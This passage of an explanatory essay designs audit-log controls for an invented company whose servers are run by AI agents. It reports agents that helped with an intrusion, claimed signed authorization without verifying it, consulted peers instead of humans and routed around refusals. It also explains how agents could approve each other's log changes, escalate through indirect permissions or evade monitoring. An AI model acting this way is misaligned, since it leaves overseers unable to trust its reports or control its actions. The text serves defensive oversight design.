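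Agents could also restrain each other. One agent found email credentials on a machine the agents had taken over and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Because this might be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), it asked the other agents to approve or veto the plan. Another agent objected, and the first dropped the plan.

This is a real refusal, and probably one between copies of the same model, since nearly all the attacking agents ran on one model. But the agent that refused, identified in the transcript as 38148C, had found working Hugging Face credentials and developed the first successful method of reading files from the company's servers. It refused to deceive a person by email but helped with a much more serious intrusion. A company could not rely on such an agent to refuse what the company would want refused.

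The agents' approval procedures were also weak. One agent proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another received a cryptographically signed approval, considered verifying the signature, and apparently ran a script without doing so. It then reported that it had acted on signed authorization. A company can fix both faults by treating silence as a refusal and having software verify every approval before an action runs.

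The agents' choice of whom to ask is harder to fix. A search of the transcripts found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did so. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead and treated the other agents as a reasonable authority.

### When agents approve one another's requests

A company could require two approvals for every log change and still have no effective control. Suppose an agent that manages disks asks to cut log retention, and an agent that manages monitoring approves. The monitoring agent then asks to silence an alert, and the disk agent approves. Each record has two names, and neither agent has approved its own request. But both agents have the job of clearing alerts, both answer to the same manager, and each will need the other's approval again. Even without agreeing to hide anything, they could remove most of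 the company's evidence by approving each other's requests.

Using models from different providers protects against a fault peculiar to one model, and the second model is less likely to share any unusual goals the first acquired in training. But the correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured suggest that this would do little to prevent ordinary mistakes that both models make. It would also do little to change the incentives in this example, because the company would still be telling both agents to clear alerts. The reviewer also needs different instructions, such as to protect evidence even when a disk is filling up.

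The company could also deny the agents any shared channel, to stop them from trading favors or pressing each other to agree, as OpenAI's agents did when they urged reluctant peers to sacrifice their own runs. Such a ban is hard to enforce, as the agents' message board showed. The request itself is also a channel, because an agent can put an argument in the reason field. The reviewer should therefore get the exact command and fetch its own evidence about the system.

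However, isolation does not prevent shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson's students were told not to talk to each other, and some of their programs still failed on the same inputs.

A fixed, rule-based gate such as Jing's cannot be persuaded, pressured or drawn into trading favors. Adding one may also reduce missed harmful requests more than adding a second model would, even if the gate misses more on its own. If a gate misses 30% of harmful requests, a model misses 5%, and their failures are independent, both will miss only 1.5%. That is about half the rate for two models that each miss 5% and whose failures have a correlation of 0.6. Nobody has measured that correlation for infrastructure changes, and a different kind of checker does not necessarily fail independently of a model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another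 kind of AI judge, although neither was a simple list of rules.

The gate works best when the command itself shows that an action is dangerous. A rule can block any retention period below 90 days, but it can't be used to predict whether a customer will need a particular file next week. The disk agent must also be unable to change the rules, as Jing assumes.

A human approver restores personal liability and is more likely to have interests separate from the agents'. But people cannot review every change. If a company's agents make 500 privileged changes a day and each takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take almost 42 hours a day. If only four of those changes needed human approval, the reviews would take 20 minutes. The best candidates for human approval are actions that are rare, hard to reverse or able to weaken the other controls.

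Human approval still doesn't guarantee that a harmful change will be caught. People share mistakes too, and none of these studies measured how often an engineer and an AI reviewer would approve the same harmful change. The list also needs careful wording. If it requires human approval only for retention cuts of more than ten days, an agent can reduce retention from 90 days to 30 in six ten-day steps without human approval.

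## A worked design for a company whose infrastructure is run by agents

Larkfield is an invented company that sells theatre tickets online. It has 400 servers, twelve engineers and a fleet of AI agents that make about 2,000 privileged changes a day. The agents run the servers, manage the login system, store the logs and handle the monitoring alerts, all through one service account. The design puts Larkfield's records out of the agents' reach but leaves the agents most of their work.

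### Six powers on paper

The fleet holds all six powers that matter here: acting on the servers, granting access, changing what the servers log (collection), shortening retention, reviewing records and deleting them. Larkfield first tries splitting the fleet into four agents, each with its own account.

| Party | Act | Grant access | Change collection | Shorten retention | Delete | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
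| Operations agent | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Identity agent | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Log agent | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitoring agent | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

This table lists only what each account may do today, and the identity agent can change that. An auditor might approve the table because it lets no agent both act on the servers and alter the record. But the identity agent could give itself the operations and log roles, delete some files, cut the retention period, and drop both roles a minute later. It might do this innocently, to clear a full disk after the log agent had stopped working.

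*An AWS Administrator Identity Crisis* (2024), an article by the security company SpecterOps, distinguishes direct permissions from indirect ones, which let the holder become an administrator by changing something else first. Larkfield's table shows only direct permissions.

### Following the credentials

A reachability test finds indirect violations of separation of duties. Each credential is a point, and an arrow runs from one to another if the holder of the first can obtain or change the second. A party can reach the credentials it holds and any others that a chain of arrows leads to from them. It fails the test if these give it both the power to act and any power to alter the record.

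The operations agent fails in two steps:

| Round | Newly reached | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Server administration | The agent holds it |
| 1 | Identity administration | The agent patches the server that runs the login system, so it can read the keys stored there |
| 2 | Log administration and monitoring | An identity administrator can grant both roles |
| 3 | Nothing | The search ends |

The diagram should also include people as points, because an engineer who writes the instructions for both the operations agent and the log agent can reach everything that either agent can.

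Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) generalized this question to whether a given party can ever acquire a given right, and proved that no procedure can answer it for every system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, this is because a set of access rules can imitate any computer program, and nobody can always predict what a program will do. The question becomes answerable if the rules cannot create new parties.

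Larkfield's test is easier because it looks at a fixed list of credentials. With 60 credentials there are at most 3,540 arrows, and the search must end within 60 rounds. Larkfield has to repeat the test whenever someone adds a credential or changes a permission, because either can change the result.

Existing tools do part of this work. *Principal Mapper* draws the users and roles in an AWS account as a graph and checks whether one of them could reach another that has a particular permission. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) collects data for similar searches across an AWS organization. According to SpecterOps, policy reviews tend to miss real attack paths because no single step is usually interesting on its own. Both tools work from AWS permissions, so Larkfield would probably have to add arrows such as "patches the login server" by hand.

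### A domain the agents cannot enter

Larkfield next puts its logs in a separate administrative domain. It opens a second cloud organization with its own login system and billing, and appoints two engineers from outside the server team to run it. The identity agent has no rights in that organization, so it cannot grant rights there to anyone.

When Larkfield repeats the test, it finds two more arrows. The agents manage staff laptops, and software that can install updates on a laptop could also copy a login session from it. The agents also run the company's email, where they could read a password-reset link. Larkfield therefore gives the log administrators laptops that the agents do not manage and mailboxes with an outside provider.

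Each server gets a send-only credential, which can add records to the archive but cannot read, replace or delete them. The main argument for this approach, given in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), is that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable or evasive it is. Giving agents broad access and trusting them to use little of it looks much less safe. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, where six chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have worked.

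An agent can still use a send-only credential to send false or useless records. If it gets stuck in a loop, it could fill the archive with millions of identical lines, and Larkfield would have to pay to store them. A strict cap on volume would be worse, because an agent that had used up its allowance could act without leaving a record. So Larkfield sets an alert for unusual volume but keeps accepting the records.

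The archive uses locked storage with a one-year retention period. The servers hold only short-lived local copies, so the agent in the full-disk example could have freed disk space by deleting them without asking anyone.

### Two approvals for a log change

The lock protects records that have already arrived, but the log administrators could still set a shorter period for new records or stop accepting records from some servers. Larkfield wants such changes to require a quorum, a minimum number of people from a chosen group who must approve each one.

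AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes one such product, in which a protected request waits for up to 24 hours while a team votes on it. A team needs at least three approvers, and at least two must agree. Silence counts as a rejection. If enough members approve, AWS runs the operation automatically with the requester's permissions. Changes to the team also need the team's approval, so an administrator cannot simply replace the people who refuse. AWS (2026) also announced quorum approval for importing root certificates, which applies even when the requester already has permission for the import.

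This would suit Larkfield well if it covered log settings, but AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists only operations on backup vaults and payment keys. Other products come closer to what Larkfield needs. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026) covers data retention settings and grants of administrative roles, which would help a company that keeps its logs in Snowflake's data storage service. Fortanix's *Account Quorum Policy* (2026) covers log management settings, but only for Fortanix's own encryption key manager.

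Larkfield therefore has to build its own quorum. It gives the permission to change log settings to a small fixed program, which runs a change only after two approvers have signed the exact text of that change. Changes to the program need the same two signatures. Fortanix lets an application serve as an approver, but Larkfield does not, because an agent that obtained the application's credentials could supply one of the two approvals.

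Having more approvers makes a prompt approval more likely but gives a thief more accounts to steal. If each approver has a 90% chance of answering within a day, the chance that at least two answer is 97.2% with three approvers and 99.95% with five. If each account has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief gets two of them rises from about 0.03% with three approvers to 0.1% with five. Larkfield chooses five because the risk of theft is small either way, and it expects approvers to be away on holiday far more often than it expects their accounts to be stolen.

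The thefts are not independent if one administrator can reset every approver's password. AWS's product had this weakness. Administrators of its login service could impersonate approvers by resetting their credentials until February, when AWS began requiring a six-digit code for each vote (AWS, 2026). The code is sent to the approver's registered email address and lasts ten minutes. It is an improvement, but at a company like Larkfield, where agents run the email, it could move the weakness from the login system to the mail server. The reachability test has to treat the quorum as a point that a party reaches only after reaching two approvers. In Larkfield's old email system, one mail administrator would have reached all five approvers.

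### When expected records stop arriving

Larkfield also needs to know when a server stops sending records. Every server therefore sends the archive a short numbered message each minute, and a program in the log domain pages a person if ten in a row go missing.

The program also needs a list of the servers that should be reporting. The operations agents create and retire servers every day, so if they kept the list, they could remove a server from it and keep using that server unrecorded. Larkfield takes the list from the cloud provider's record of running servers, which the agents cannot edit.

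Larkfield also watches for accounts that leave its organization, because logging rules set for the whole organization no longer apply to them. Since May, AWS has automatically recorded an event in an organization's management account whenever another account joins or leaves (AWS, 2026). Larkfield sends a copy of these events to the log domain.

The minute-by-minute messages would continue if an agent turned off only the recording of file deletions. To catch this, a small program on each server deletes a harmless test file every hour, and the alarm program checks for a matching record. The test should reveal a careless settings change within about an hour. It is much weaker against deliberate concealment, because an agent that controls the server could write the matching record itself.

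Even if each server has an innocent gap only once in 100 days, 400 servers will produce four false alarms a day. Someone will soon want to extend the ten-minute limit to an hour. This may be reasonable, but it would also give an agent an hour to work unrecorded, so Larkfield requires two approvals for the change. The alarm program also sends a message every morning to confirm that it is running, because a night without alarms could otherwise mean that the program had failed.

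### Breaking the glass

A quorum can be too slow in an emergency, and AWS advises against multi-party approval for operations that must run immediately. Most of Larkfield's emergencies don't need a quorum, because the agents can restart servers and restore ticket sales without touching the log domain. But suppose a security certificate expires at 3 a.m. and the archive starts rejecting every record. Only one log administrator is awake, and the servers can hold just six hours of unsent records.

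Larkfield gives each log administrator a sealed emergency credential for such cases. It lasts one hour and can repair collection settings, but it cannot shorten retention or grant access to anyone. Each use immediately alerts all five approvers and an outside auditor. Two approvers, neither of whom made the repair, review it the next working day and decide whether to keep it. The administrator could still misuse that hour by turning collection off, but the approvers and the auditor would know when the hour began.

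The company must also prepare for losing approvers. Fortanix warns that a company can permanently lose administrative control if its approval rules are badly maintained. It recommends having more approvers than the minimum and removing people from the rules before they leave the company. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes test votes that show whether approvers are still active and reachable. Larkfield runs a similar test every three months.

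AWS also lets a company regain access to its backups when the original account is compromised or inaccessible. The company requests access from a clean recovery account. If the approval team votes yes, AWS shares the backup vault with that account, and it logs the whole process. A company could keep a backup of its log archive in such a vault.

One route to deletion remains, because closing the cloud account would destroy even the locked records. Larkfield's finance director keeps the password for the account's root login, and its law firm keeps the security key that the login also requires. The finished table looks like this:

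| Party | Act | Grant access | Change collection | Shorten retention | Delete | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations agent | Yes | No | On its servers, with a likely alarm | No | Local copies only | No |
| Identity agent | By granting itself a role | Outside the log domain only | As for the operations agent | No | Local copies only | By granting itself a role |
| Monitoring agent | No | No | No | No | No | Sorts alerts |
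| Log administrators | No | By quorum, in the log domain | By quorum, or alone in an emergency | By quorum, for new records only | No | No |
| Security analyst | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Finance director and law firm together | No | No | No | No | By closing the account | No |

The identity agent can still gain the power to act, but neither it nor the operations agent can reach records in the archive. Their remaining power over log collection is the weakest point in the table. An agent that fully controls a server can always interfere with what the server reports, and Larkfield can only make the interference easier to notice.

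### Someone has to patch the log servers

The cloud provider maintains the archive's storage, but Larkfield runs four servers that receive the records and make them searchable. These servers need security updates, and whoever installs the updates could change what the servers record. If Larkfield has agents install them, those agents need their own logs, on a server that also needs updates.

Larkfield can limit the problem by reducing what the updates can affect. The four servers can add records to the locked storage but cannot delete any, so a bad update could falsify or lose new records but not old ones. Larkfield then has four choices of administrator:

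| Administrator | Cost | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's own engineers | About 74 hours a year, including approvals | They may be friends with the server team or hand the work to an agent |
| Agents from a different vendor | Model fees, and staff to manage their access and instructions | Correlated failure, or malicious instructions hidden in the logs |
| Outside provider | A regular fee and slower changes | Its staff may see customer data, and it may use similar agents itself |
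| Fixed automation | Time to build it and check each change to its code | It installs a harmful update as readily as a good one, and whoever edits it inherits its powers |

The estimate of 74 hours a year includes 48 hours of patching, at four hours a month, and 26 hours of quorum approvals. It excludes night on-call duty, which would soon tire a team of two.

Using a different vendor's agents is probably the worst of the four options for this job. Log entries contain text written by other agents and outside visitors, so reading them would expose the agents to prompt injection. If the same manager directs both groups of agents, that manager can also influence both.

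Larkfield chooses fixed automation for routine updates. Every week a program replaces each log server with a fresh copy built from the supplier's latest release, without anyone logging in. Larkfield's engineers handle failures and approve changes to the program. A smaller company with no one outside its server team would do better to pay a provider.

This makes the endless chain of watchers unnecessary, although there is still a last administrator. The log administrators have no power over ticket sales, so they have few mistakes there to hide. They could still alter records to hide mistakes in their own work or as a favor to a colleague, so Larkfield sends a fingerprint of the archive to its outside auditor every hour. The auditor can detect a rewritten record but has no access to either domain.

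### 2,000 approvals a day

Larkfield could have tried to avoid most of this by having a person approve everything the agents do. At five minutes each, 2,000 approvals a day would take about 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 people, and Larkfield has twelve engineers. It expects only about three changes a week to the log configuration. Two people approve each change, which at five minutes per approval takes half an hour a week in total.

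People who face too many requests also stop reading them closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts. That alone does not prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. The same article describes a better test, in which one ordinary prompt was replaced by a clearly dangerous command for each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

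Requiring more than one approver adds very little when the approvers are tired. If two approvers each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous requests, about 75% would still get past both. At the 5% catch rate, about 90% would.

Anthropic ran this study to support a product that replaces manual approval with an automated check, and that check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than Larkfield's engineers would be. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

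Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found somewhat better results among 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who judged each action separately approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions the system then showed them. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later.

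Larkfield should therefore decide as much as it can in advance. Its rules never allow an agent to request shorter log retention, so a tired engineer can't approve one. A fixed gate and an automated reviewer handle the 2,000 daily changes. A person then checks a random 1% of them, which takes 100 minutes a day for 20 checks.

People may not read log changes carefully even when there are only three a week. Even the testers who had seen few prompts missed most of the dangerous commands. How a request describes its effects may matter more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. Larkfield's approvers see a sentence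 such as "New records from all 400 servers will expire after 30 days instead of 365", which the fixed program writes, not whoever wants the change.

An agent may also try another approach after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several of an agent's requests, then saw it continue another way and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. At Larkfield, an agent that could not delete old records might reduce logging on the servers to save space. The hourly test deletion would catch one such workaround, and the security analyst looks for others after every refusal.

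### Who is responsible for the audit trail

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) is a report on AI safety research by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its guidance on managing AI agents divides responsibility for audit trails among three parties. Developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning. Deployers, the organizations that use the agents, configure that logging, protect the logs and make tampering evident. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the software that assigns their tasks (the orchestration layer) has to keep their records coherent.

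At Larkfield, the supplier of the agent software has the first duty and Larkfield has the other two. But the operations agent runs the orchestration software, so in practice it would be responsible for keeping its own trail coherent. If it recorded a deletion under the wrong task number, a reviewer might blame the agent that requested that other task. Larkfield therefore has the fixed gate assign the numbers instead.

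The guidance is less strict about logs than about stopping an agent. Its examples of ways to stop an agent include override mechanisms that are "architecturally independent of agent control", but its section on auditability does not recommend the same independence for log administration. A deployer could therefore follow the advice on tamper evidence and still let its agents run the archive. Bengio and colleagues also say that their controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and leave out agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong goals. The reachability test still applies to such agents because it depends on what an agent can reach, regardless of its motive.
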